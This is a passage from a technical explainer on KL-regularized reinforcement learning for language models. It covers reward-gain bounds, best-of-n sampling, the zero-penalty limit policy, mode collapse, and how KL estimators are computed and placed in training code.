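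The proof uses the entropy inequality. For any function f of the response and any policy π,

average of f under π ≤ KL(π, π_ref) + log( average of exp(f) under π_ref )

This restates the earlier result that no policy scores above β log Z, with f in place of r/β. Setting f = t · (r − μ) for a positive t, applying the sub-Gaussian condition and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

The inequality holds for every positive t, so the best limit comes from the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. That value is t = √(2 · KL)/σ, and substituting it gives

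gain ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this short argument as one step towards a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data. Mroueh derives the same limit and emphasizes that a better training algorithm cannot exceed it. The limit depends only on the reward's distribution under the reference, and it applies to every policy, not only to tilts of the reference.

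The variance factor can be much larger than the variance. For example, if the reward is 0 or 1 and the reference solves a prompt once in a hundred attempts, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and a policy that always succeeds has a divergence of 4.6 nats. Using the standard deviation as σ would limit the gain to 0.30, but the actual gain is 0.99. For a reward confined to a range of width w, setting σ to w/2 always gives a valid limit. Here that limit is 1.52, which is useless because the reward cannot exceed 1. The square-root formula is therefore of little use for predicting what training can achieve on verifiable rewards with low success rates.

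Heavier tails in the reward distribution raise the limit. For rewards with sub-gamma tails, Mroueh gives a limit of σ · √(2 · KL) + c · KL, where c measures how slowly the tail falls off. The second term grows in proportion to the divergence and eventually becomes the larger of the two. He suggests that a reference policy with a heavier-tailed reward distribution would therefore allow larger gains.

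The exact formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues agrees with the square-root scaling when the reward is normally distributed under the reference policy. In that case, each of the two divergences in the Jeffreys sum is σ²/(2β²) and the gain is σ²/β. The formula also shows that the square-root law does not hold for every reward, since the two-response case departs from it. Their claim that the formula disproves the scaling is therefore too strong.

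### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. It involves no training and no β, but the response it returns still has a probability distribution, so we can plot best-of-n on the same graph as the tilted policies.

To find its divergence, rank the reference's responses by reward and let u be the fraction that score below a given response. If ties are impossible, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw, and the largest of n draws has density n · uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average, over winning responses, of the logarithm of that density:

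KL = ln n + (n − 1) · (average of ln u for the winner) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

because the average of ln u for the winner is −1/n. The reward's scale has no effect, since only the ranking matters.

Many papers used this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound for a model with a finite set of responses. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ, so its divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

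The expression is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, as with long, open-ended text. It overestimates the divergence when n is large compared with 1/p, where p is the probability of the winning response. Beirami and colleagues found that it was too high for a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?" even when n was about 20. An overestimate makes best-of-n look worse than it is, because a graph of reward against divergence then plots its reward at too large a divergence. Mroueh extended the bound to cover ties and infinite sets of responses, and showed that it becomes an equality when the reward is continuous and no two responses have the same reward.

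The next table compares best-of-n with the tilted policy that has the same divergence, for normally distributed rewards with σ = 1. The last column gives the tilted policy's β.

| n | Divergence (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Highest possible gain | Matching β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 0.29 |

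Best-of-n achieves between 91 and 94 percent of the possible gain, but each additional nat of divergence requires almost three times as many samples. Matching the 50 nats of β = 0.1 would take about 10²² samples.

Best-of-n comes even closer to the best policy with the same divergence when they are compared on win rate, the probability that a response beats a fresh one from the reference. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time, and close to that when ties are rare. With n = 10, it wins 90.91 percent of the time, compared with 90.95 percent for the best policy. These results do not transfer directly to expected reward, because win rate and best-of-n selection depend only on how responses rank, while expected reward also depends on how far the best responses score above the rest.

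Policies with similar divergence and reward can still behave differently. Beirami and colleagues examined an example in which the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. They found that best-of-n and the tilted policies distributed probability quite differently among these responses but had nearly the same win rate at each divergence.

According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that best-of-n converges to the optimal tilted policy as n grows, but only for linear rewards and language models whose tokens do not depend on earlier ones. Real systems meet neither condition. Mroueh gives a bound for finite n and rewards between −M and M, but it contains the factor exp(2M/β). As β falls, this factor grows faster than the rest of the bound can shrink, so the bound is informative only for policies very close to the reference.

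Two variants of best-of-n come closer to the tilted policy. Soft best-of-n is the weighted random choice among candidates described earlier, with α = 1. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that its divergence from the tilted policy shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Best-of-Poisson draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and closely approximates the tilted policy when rewards are uniformly distributed.

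### What trained policies achieve

In 2022, Bai and colleagues observed that reward during reinforcement learning rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh argues that this finding and similar curves by Gao and colleagues reflect the information-theoretic limit.

But a square-root curve is weak evidence that training is close to that limit. Near the reference, a small change in the policy changes the expected reward in proportion to its size and the divergence in proportion to the square of that size. So along almost any smooth path that raises reward, the gain is at first proportional to √KL. Training that achieved half the possible gain at every divergence would produce a curve of the same shape at half the height. To judge efficiency, we have to compare the curve's height with the optimum.

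Ziegler and colleagues made that comparison in 2019, with a 124-million-parameter model and a sentiment classifier's output as the reward. Because this reward was a known function, they could estimate the optimum by reweighting samples from the reference. After 2 million training episodes, the number used in their main experiments, the policies' reward was well below the estimated optimum at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

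Their estimate covered only the smaller divergences. The policies continued to gain reward at larger ones, where the team could not draw enough samples to estimate the optimum. Reweighting N sampled responses can never produce a divergence above ln N, so reaching 20 nats this way would take at least 485 million samples per prompt.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger models and added best-of-n. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr to respond safely to harmful prompts, and the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia to summarize Reddit posts. For each task, they estimated the curve from 10,000 reference samples per prompt and ran PPO and GRPO with a range of settings. The table shows the largest gain each method reached within the range of the estimated curve, which ended at 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 for summarization.

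| | Safety | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated optimum | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

Best-of-n reached at least 98 percent of the estimated optimum, GRPO between 73 and 77 percent, and PPO between 55 and 75 percent. Best-of-n scores so high at this end of the curve partly because of how the optimum is estimated. With 10,000 samples, the estimated divergence cannot exceed ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, and the estimated reward cannot exceed the highest in the sample. Best-of-n with n up to 10,000 selects almost the same responses, so the two have to agree. The true optimum at 9 nats could be higher than either. The paper also reports agreement at smaller divergences, which is better evidence that best-of-n is close to optimal and fits the 91 to 94 percent calculated above for normal rewards.

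The paper attributes the shortfall of PPO and GRPO to a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. The 2019 result suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of it, which is that training stopped too soon. The points on the paper's graphs are checkpoints taken during training, and most of the safety runs used coefficients of 0.02 or less. A policy still training toward a strongly tilted optimum may reach a divergence of 5 nats without earning the highest reward possible at that divergence. Testing this explanation would require training runs to convergence, each with a coefficient chosen so that its optimum lies inside the measured range.

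## What the optimum becomes as the penalty vanishes

As β falls towards zero, the tilted policy's probability of producing any response that scores below the maximum approaches zero. The responses that share the maximum keep the same proportions relative to each other as under the reference.

### The limit policy

For a given prompt, let M be the highest reward, S the set of responses that earn it, and p the total probability that the reference gives to S. Assume that p is above zero. Dividing the top and bottom of the tilted-policy formula by exp(M/β) gives

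π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( −(M − r(y))/β ) / ( p + T )

where T is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(−(M − r(y))/β) over all responses outside S.

For a response in S, the exponential equals 1 at every β. For any other response, it tends to zero with β, so every term of T does too. No term exceeds π_ref(y), and the reference's probabilities sum to one, so T itself tends to zero even when there are infinitely many responses. This leaves

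π*(y) → π_ref(y) / p for y in S, and π*(y) → 0 otherwise

which is the reference restricted to S and renormalized. To find the divergence, take the logarithm of π*(y)/π_ref(y) and average it over the tilted policy, whose expected reward is R:

KL(π*, π_ref) = −log( p + T ) − (M − R)/β

The last term also tends to zero. When there is a gap below M, M − R shrinks exponentially in 1/β, and when there is no gap, an argument similar to the one for T applies. The divergence therefore tends to −log p from below, since neither T nor M − R can be negative.

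Suppose a prompt asks for a prime number between 20 and 30, and the reference answers 23 with probability 0.09, 29 with probability 0.01, and the wrong answer, 27, with probability 0.90. If both correct answers have a reward of 1 and the wrong one has a reward of 0, the limit policy answers 23 with probability 0.9 and 29 with probability 0.1. Its KL divergence from the reference is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If only 29 earned the top reward, the limit policy would always answer 29, and its divergence would be 4.61 nats.

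If a single response has the highest reward, the limit is a deterministic policy that returns that response. This is likely with a learned reward model, because its finely graded scores rarely tie. With a 0/1 reward, many responses tie, and the limit is the reference policy conditioned on success.

Song and Zhu calculated how quickly the tilted policy approaches its limit. Let Δ be the gap between the highest and second-highest rewards, and q the reference's probability of a second-best response. For small β,

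M − R ≈ Δ · (q/p) · exp(−Δ/β)

and the policy's entropy exceeds its limiting value by roughly 1/β times as much. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, the reward is 0.0004 below its maximum and the entropy about 0.004 nats above its limit. Song and Zhu compared these curves with their trained policies for one starting step of the safety-test task. They took the maximum reward, the gap and the limiting entropy from the task's definition and fitted a single amplitude to both curves. The measurements agreed with the curves at small β and departed from them at larger values, where the approximation no longer applies.

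### Setting the coefficient to exactly zero

At β = 0, any policy that gives only responses in S attains the maximum expected reward, however it divides its probability among them. Dymetman points out that with 0/1 rewards, infinitely many policies are therefore equally good under the objective.

Any positive β breaks the tie in favor of the limit policy. If a policy gives only responses in S, its divergence from the reference is ln(1/p) plus its divergence from the limit policy, so the limit policy has the smallest penalty among these policies. The table shows the objective for three policies that always name a prime.

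| Policy | Divergence (nats) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.0001 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 nine times in ten, otherwise 29 | 2.30 | 0.97697 | 0.99977 | 1 |
| Always 23 | 2.41 | 0.97592 | 0.99976 | 1 |
| Always 29 | 4.61 | 0.95395 | 0.99954 | 1 |

The objective ranks policies with the same reward in the same order at every positive β, but the differences between them shrink in proportion to β and disappear at zero. A very small coefficient still determines a unique optimum, but it gives training only a weak signal favoring that optimum over other policies with the same reward.

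At β = 0, the result depends on the algorithm and its starting point. If training starts from the reference and takes very small natural-gradient steps with exact gradients, each answer's logit changes in proportion to its reward. The odds of 23 against 29 then stay at 9 to 1, and training moves through the tilted policies in order of falling β toward the limit policy.

Ordinary gradient ascent, with one logit for each answer, also multiplies each change by the answer's current probability, so 23 gains faster than 29 although both are correct. By the time 99 percent of answers are correct, 23 is about 240 times as likely as 29, and the ratio continues to grow. Gradient ascent therefore moves towards a single answer, while the other algorithm preserves the reference's proportions, even though both maximize the same objective from the same start.

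Training at a small positive β can miss the limit policy in the same way. Dymetman used a model of three-token sequences in which 9 of the 27 sequences were correct. Even when the model could represent the limit policy, exact gradient ascent from the reference collapsed towards one correct sequence at small β. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. A more restricted model, whose last token could depend only on the second, could not represent the limit policy. At β = 0.1, this model produced one sequence 97 percent of the time.

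The reference can still influence the optimum at β = 0 if the reward depends on it. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) considers a reward equal to the response's log-probability under the base model. With no penalty, the optimal policy produces only the base model's most likely sequences. This policy resembles imitation in that the base model assigns these sequences high probability, but it loses almost all of that model's variety.

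### How small β must be

The formula for π* also shows how small β must be before the best responses dominate. If every response outside S scores at least Δ below M, T is at most (1 − p) · exp(−Δ/β), so

probability of S ≥ p / [ p + (1 − p) · exp(−Δ/β) ]

The right-hand side is at least one half when

β ≤ Δ / ln( (1 − p)/p )

for p below one half. If p is one half or more, S has at least half the probability at every β. To guarantee a share m instead of one half, add ln(m/(1 − m)) to the denominator, which is 4.6 for a share of 99 percent. The table gives both thresholds for Δ = 1.

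| Reference probability of the best set | β for at least half | β for at least 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.455 | 0.147 |
| 0.01 | 0.218 | 0.109 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.072 | 0.054 |
| e⁻⁵⁰ (about 2 × 10⁻²²) | 0.020 | 0.018 |

A probability of e⁻⁵⁰ is not unusual for a specific piece of text. A 100-token response has this probability if the reference gives each token a probability of about 0.61. The best set is therefore very improbable under the reference if it consists of one long response, but it may be probable if it contains every correct solution to a problem.

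The threshold depends only logarithmically on p, so making the best set ten times rarer adds 2.3 to the denominator. The threshold is proportional to Δ, so a gap of 0.01 instead of 1 requires a β one hundred times smaller. With a learned reward model, the best response may score only slightly higher than the next, so the policy could spread its probability over several near-best responses at any practical β. The same inequality covers this case if S is any group of responses that all score at least Δ above the rest.

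For 0/1 rewards the threshold is exact, because every response outside S scores exactly Δ lower. For other rewards it is a lower bound on the true threshold. In the four-response example, p is 0.01 and Δ is 1, so the formula guarantees response D half the probability at β = 0.22. The optimal policy already gives D half the probability at about β = 0.40, because A and B score well below the second-best response.

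When p is small, a narrow range of coefficients separates imitation from maximization. With p = e⁻⁵⁰ and a 0/1 reward, the optimal policy succeeds 1 percent of the time at β = 0.022 and 99 percent at β = 0.018. Someone who tried only 0.1 and 0.01 would find near-imitation at 0.1 and near-certain success at 0.01, if training reached the optimum. Training probably would not reach it, because sampling from the reference would take about 5 × 10²¹ attempts to find one success.

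In a single training run, the same β can put the optimal policy close to the maximum reward on one prompt and close to the reference on another. With a 0/1 reward and β = 0.05, the odds of success rise by a factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million. On a prompt that the reference solves one time in ten, the optimal policy fails about twice in 100 million attempts. On a prompt where the reference's success probability is e⁻⁵⁰, the odds of success rise only to e⁻³⁰, and the optimal policy is almost identical to the reference. The policy also stays close to the reference on a prompt whose responses all have nearly equal rewards, but there it has little reward to gain, whereas on the very hard prompt it misses almost all of the available reward.

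Dymetman makes a similar comparison between reference models. Reaching a 90 percent success rate requires a β of 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10 percent of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds 50 percent of the time. A reference that already succeeds 90 percent of the time needs no tilt. He suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it. A target rate is easier to interpret than β, but the calculation requires an estimate of the reference's success rate, and one β would still produce different rates on different prompts.

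### Distribution collapse

Korbak and colleagues argue that maximizing expected reward is the wrong goal for a language model, even with a perfect reward. That goal suits a policy in the usual sense, which should choose the best action, but a generative model should represent a varied distribution of text. Without a penalty, putting any probability on a response with less than the maximum reward lowers the objective, so if there is a single best response, the optimal policy gives it all the probability. They call this distribution collapse.

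Korbak and colleagues distinguish collapse from two more familiar problems. One is insufficient exploration, in which training settles on a mediocre response because it never samples a better one. But the optimum would still be a single response even if the trainer could sample uniformly from every possible sequence. The other is an inaccurate reward. They say that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want the model to generate only the highest-reward response.

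They cite losses of fluency and variety in systems for translation, summarization, story writing, dialogue and code. These systems relied on imperfect scores, so we can't tell from the examples how much of the damage a perfect reward would have prevented. Without a penalty, a policy trained on a perfect reward should not produce the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues obtained, but it would give the same excellent response every time it saw a given prompt.

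Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that someone asking for a translation or a summary may care only about the best output for that text. They still give two reasons to keep a full distribution. One is that its probabilities can express uncertainty, and larger models' estimates of their own uncertainty are often well calibrated. If a policy always gives the same answer, its probabilities carry no such information.

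Their other reason is that a model's single most likely output is often poor, and methods that use many samples can do better, such as sampling several solutions to a problem and taking the most common answer. This reason is weaker if the reward is perfect, because the response with the highest reward is then the best by assumption, and it need not be the most likely one under the original model. The reason is stronger in practice, where the response a reward model scores highest may not be the best.

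Much of the disagreement depends on whether the desired quality is a property of one response or of a set of responses. Ten copies of the best story idea are a poor answer to someone who wants alternatives. A reward that scores responses one at a time cannot measure variety across them, however accurate the scores are. A deterministic policy loses little when a question has one short correct answer.

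### Collapse with the penalty in place

Korbak and colleagues present the KL penalty as the remedy because it makes the optimum a distribution instead of a single response. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) formalizes this claim. If the reference gives every action some probability, the penalized optimum does too, and the paper concludes from this that the policy cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution. The premise is correct, but a policy can give every response some probability and still give one of them nearly all of it.

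GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings have this effect. They define modes as distinct groups of high-reward responses, and call a policy multimodal only if it gives all high-reward responses high probability. They identify two reasons why the optimum may not be multimodal.

When β is small, a small difference in reward can make one response vastly more likely than another. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and one scores 0.1 higher, a β of 0.001 makes the better one e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, or about 10⁴³. GX-Chen and colleagues call this β commonly used. At 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as TRL's default, the better response is only about 12 times as likely. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus would not help, because the reward difference still enters through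 an exponential.

Equal rewards cause a different problem. The optimal policy keeps the reference's odds between equally rewarded responses, so lowering β makes wrong solutions less likely but does not make a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one. Among correct responses, the optimum is exactly as varied as the reference, so whether it counts as collapsed depends on the policy it is compared with.

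When two modes have different rewards, which one the policy favours depends on β. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one mode had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The more likely mode in the trained policies switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as this formula predicts. Only coefficients near 0.132 give both modes substantial probability, and with more than two modes there may be no β that balances all of them.

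The team also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty ended with the model giving only one number. Most settled on 1, which the original model preferred.

The penalty did not prevent collapse in these runs, but they are weak evidence that the optimum caused it. With equal rewards, the optimum preserves the original odds between 1 and 2 instead of making them more extreme. The optimum also cannot explain the minority of runs that settled on the number that was less likely under the original model. Training dynamics like those described earlier, together with chance differences in sampling, are a more plausible cause.

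GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that the optimum is varied by design. Their method picks an anchor z, the high-reward response that the reference finds most likely, and replaces the reward of every response y above a threshold with

r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

A response that is rarer under the reference gets a larger bonus, just enough to cancel its lower probability. The optimal policy then gives equal probability to all responses above the threshold. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. Among those above it, the penalty acts only as an entropy bonus, as in the α = 0 case of the family that Wang and colleagues studied. With this change, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 almost equally often.

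The gains were smaller on open-ended chat prompts. GX-Chen and colleagues estimated the number of meaningfully distinct answers at 4.01 for the original 1.7-billion-parameter model, 3.96 after GRPO and 4.14 after training with their method and the usual KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the GRPO run showed no clear collapse for the new method to correct. The new method did score higher on a separate reward model, at 1.45 compared with 1.32 for GRPO. Giving all good responses equal probability may also be a poor choice when the reference's preferences among them are useful, such as a preference for a clear proof of a theorem over a clumsy one.

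*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected-reward term, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of that outcome, which gives rare successes larger updates. Without a penalty, the outcome probabilities then become proportional to the rewards. Adding the penalty puts the policy somewhere between those proportions and the reference, so β is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

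### Responses out of reach and rewards without a maximum

In the derivation above, M is the highest reward among responses the reference policy can produce, because no finite reward can offset the penalty on a response with zero reference probability. Wang and colleagues also state this restriction.

At β = 0 the restriction disappears. Suppose a response with zero reference probability has a reward of 100, while every response the reference can produce has a reward of 1 or less. The optimal policy never gives that response when β is positive, however small, and always gives it when β is zero. In this case the limit policy is not optimal at β = 0.

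Language models normally give every token a positive probability, so exact zeros arise mainly from truncating the distribution, for instance by allowing only the most likely tokens. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if the order of the divergence is reversed, so that the penalty averages over the reference's responses instead of the policy's, the optimum can include responses with zero reference probability, because such responses never enter the average.

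The limit policy also requires a maximum reward. If responses can have any length n and the reward is 1 − 1/n, longer responses always score higher, but none reaches 1. The tilted policy exists for every positive β because the rewards are bounded. As β falls toward zero, its probability moves to ever longer responses and the divergence grows without bound. The probability of any particular response tends to zero, so there is no limit policy. There is no optimal policy at β = 0 either, because for any policy, another has a higher expected reward.

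If rewards are unbounded, there may be no optimal policy even when β is positive. Suppose the reference gives a response of length n with probability 2⁻ⁿ and the reward is n. A policy that always gives a response of length n scores n − β · n · ln 2, so each extra token adds 1 − 0.693β to the objective. When β is below 1.44, the objective grows without limit as n increases. If the rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, no positive β is large enough to guarantee an optimum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the consequences for imperfect rewards.

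Real systems limit the length of a response, so the set of possible responses is finite and a maximum reward must exist. The reference policy may still give the best response a probability as low as e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If the gap between the best and second-best rewards is 1, the optimal policy could remain far from its limit until β fell to about 0.001.

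## What a published coefficient means: how the penalty is computed in training

The formula for the tilted policy assumes that β multiplies the KL divergence of a whole response. Training programs approximate that penalty in different ways, so the effect of β varies. Two papers can report β = 0.04 with the same reward even though their training runs push towards very different policies, for instance because one run sums the penalty over a response's tokens and the other averages it.

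### Estimating the divergence from one token

To calculate the exact divergence between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions at each position, a trainer would have to sum over the whole vocabulary, which for GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens. Trainers instead estimate the divergence from the sampled token alone to save memory, according to *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023).

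The three common estimators, k1, k2 and k3, get their names from a 2020 note by John Schulman. Let w be the reference's probability of the sampled token divided by the policy's. Then

k1 = −log w

k2 = ½ · (log w)²

k3 = w − 1 − log w

In the earlier two-response example, let each response be a single token. The reference gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

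| Sampled token | w | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.556 | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| B | 5 | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average over the policy | 1 | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |

The exact divergence is 0.368 nats, so k1 and k3 are correct on average and k2 is too low. The estimator k3 adds w − 1 to k1. This term averages to zero if the policy gives some probability to every token the reference can produce. It keeps k3 from being negative and removes most of the noise when the policy is close to the reference. For a policy of 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is 0.005 nats, and the standard deviation is 0.1 for k1 and 0.0007 for k3. At 0.9 and 0.1, k3 no longer has this advantage, as the standard deviation is 0.66 for k1 and 0.67 for k3.

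According to *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation*, AlpacaFarm, a software framework for research on learning from feedback, reduced the noise by replacing negative values of the estimate with zero, which introduces a bias. In the example, B's k1 becomes 0 and the average rises to 0.529. Despite the larger estimate, the penalty has a weaker effect on training. Subtracting a negative k1 raises the modified reward of a response that the policy gives less often than the reference does, which keeps such responses from disappearing. Replacing the negative k1 with zero removes that increase. If A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0 and β is 2, training with k1 subtracted from the reward settles where the policy answers A 62 percent of the time. When negative values are replaced by zero, it settles at 82 percent. At β = 1, the figures are 73 and 100 percent.

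### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

An estimator with the correct average can still push the policy in the wrong direction. Changing the model's parameters affects the average of an estimator k in two ways. It changes the value of k for each response, and it changes how often the policy produces each response. The gradient therefore has two terms:

gradient of E[k] = E[ gradient of k ] + E[ k · gradient of log π(y) ]

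Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that the usual implementations each keep only one of the two terms. A program that subtracts the penalty from the reward treats k as a fixed number, like the reward, so it keeps the second term. A program that adds the penalty to the loss differentiates k, but automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling step, so the program keeps the first term.

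With k1, the second term is the gradient of the KL divergence. The first term is the average gradient of log π, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one, so a k1 penalty in the loss adds only noise to the gradient.

The next table gives the average gradient with respect to the policy's log-odds of A over B for each combination in the example. The correct value is 0.198. A positive gradient means the penalty lowers the odds of A, moving the policy back towards the reference.

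| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.198 | 0 |
| k2 | −0.101 | 0.198 |
| k3 | −0.202 | 0.400 |

With k3 in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference. The policy already gives B too rarely, but B's k3 is 2.391 and A's is 0.143, so subtracting them from the reward makes B rarer still. In general, this penalty acts like the ordinary KL divergence minus the KL divergence in the opposite order. The subtracted divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving a response approaches zero, so the penalty ends up rewarding the policy for making that response rarer.

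With k3 in the loss, the penalty's gradient is only that of the KL divergence taken in the opposite order, so the policy settles at the kind of point that Vojnovic and Yun found for GRPO. For a 0/1 reward, β = 0.05 and a reference that succeeds half the time, the policy settles at a failure rate of about two in a billion with k1 in the reward, compared with 2.4 percent with k3 in the loss.

Although k2 gives the wrong divergence, its gradient in the loss is correct in this one-token example. For longer responses, the gradient is correct only if k2 squares the log-ratio of the whole response. Squaring each token's log-ratio and adding the results leaves out an early token's effect on the divergence at later positions. With k1 in the reward, each token's update can include the penalties on all later tokens, so the usual token-by-token calculation remains exact.

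The penalty's placement also determines whether clipping affects it. A penalty in the reward becomes part of the advantage, so when PPO's clipping removes a token's gradient, it removes the penalty's contribution too. GRPO places the penalty outside the clipped term, so the penalty still contributes a gradient when a token is clipped.

### How the combinations behave in training

Shah and colleagues first checked the gradients on a small model of binary sequences, for which they could calculate the exact values. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They tested k1 and k3 in both positions, but not k2.

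The two combinations that are broken in theory did badly. With k3 in the reward, performance collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, some Qwen runs and every Llama run except the one at β = 0.1 became unstable. The stable Qwen runs performed about as well as runs without a penalty, as expected if the penalty's gradient averages zero.

The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen with k1 in the reward scored on average 6.21 percent higher, in relative terms, on mathematics tests and 19.06 percent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama scored 15.94 percent higher on mathematics and 3.65 percent higher on the science tests. Shah and colleagues conclude that correct gradients should be the default.

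At the same β, k3 in the loss can restrain the policy more than k1 in the reward does, as the resting points above show, and lower coefficients improved performance in both arrangements. Some of the advantage of k1 in the reward may therefore come from a weaker restraint rather than from the correct gradient. Comparing runs that reached the same measured divergence, rather than runs with the same β, would be a fairer test.

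The analysis so far assumes that the current policy produced the samples. In asynchronous training, some machines generate responses while others update the model, so the samples come from a slightly older policy and all four combinations have biased gradients. Shah and colleagues describe a correction that Zhang and colleagues proposed for a penalty in the loss. It multiplies each token's estimate by the ratio of the current policy's probability of that token to the older policy's.

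The correction also helps when the two policies are identical. The ratio then equals one, but its gradient equals the gradient of log π, so differentiating the product restores the missing second term. For k3 in the example, this adds −0.202 to 0.400, giving the correct 0.198. For long responses, the correction is exact only for the divergence at each position with the preceding text held fixed. An exact correction for the whole response would need the product of all token ratios, which is very noisy.

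Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B asynchronously on arithmetic puzzles without such a correction, using β = 0.005. Training was again stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with the other two combinations and with no penalty.

### Summing or averaging over tokens

The token penalties for a response add up to β times an estimate of its whole-response divergence. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the token-level and response-level objectives are equivalent when there is no discounting, which shrinks later rewards by a constant factor per step. Ziegler and colleagues used no discounting, and neither do Brown and colleagues for language models. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, the reward at the end of a 1,000-token response, seen from the first token, would shrink to about 1/23,000 of its value, while the penalties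 on the next few tokens would keep nearly all of theirs.

A program can instead average the token penalties over the length of the response. Suppose it does this with β = 0.04 and does not divide the reward term by length. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the objective is

reward − 0.04 · (sum of token penalties) / 1,000 = reward − 0.00004 · (sum of token penalties)

so the coefficient per response is 0.00004. At the rate of 0.42 nats per token from the earlier example, the response diverges by 417 nats. The penalty is 16.7 units of reward with summing and 0.017 with averaging. If the reward is 0 or 1, the first penalty is larger than any possible gain, and the second hardly matters.

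This conversion does not apply if the program divides the whole loss by length, including the reward term. Both terms then shrink by the same factor, so the coefficient per response stays at 0.04. Dividing by length still reduces the weight of a long response's update relative to a short one's.

The conversion also assumes that every response has the same length. If the program averages within each response, the coefficient is 0.00008 for 500 tokens and 0.00002 for 2,000, so no single value describes the run. The policy can also reduce its penalty by adding tokens on which it agrees with the reference, because they leave the total divergence unchanged but increase the number it is divided by. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch gives every response in it the same coefficient, β divided by the batch's mean length, but that coefficient still falls if responses become longer during training.

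Even with equal lengths, 0.00004 is a coefficient on the ordinary KL divergence only if the penalty's gradient is correct. With k3 in the loss, it multiplies the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. If the program also standardizes rewards within each group and their standard deviation is below one, the equivalent coefficient for raw rewards is even smaller.

### Published coefficients

Ziegler and colleagues used fixed coefficients for their two summarization tasks, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Their rewards had unit variance, so a reward increase of one standard deviation canceled the penalty for 10 nats of divergence in the first task and 33 in the second.

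Current coefficients are usually smaller. Lambert describes modern practice as using a small fixed β or, in many recipes with verifiable rewards, no penalty. He gives a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss for open-instruct, an open-source training program. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 0.005 to train models on mathematics problems without giving them the correct answers.

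| Source and task | β | Reward scale | Place of the penalty | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 (history): news summaries | 0.1 | Mean 0, variance 1 over the reference's responses | Reward, k1 | Sum over tokens |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 (history): Reddit summaries | 0.03 | As above | Reward, k1 | Sum over tokens |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025: mathematics | 0.05 to 1 (test values) | 0 or 1 | Reward or loss, k1 or k3 | Sum over tokens |
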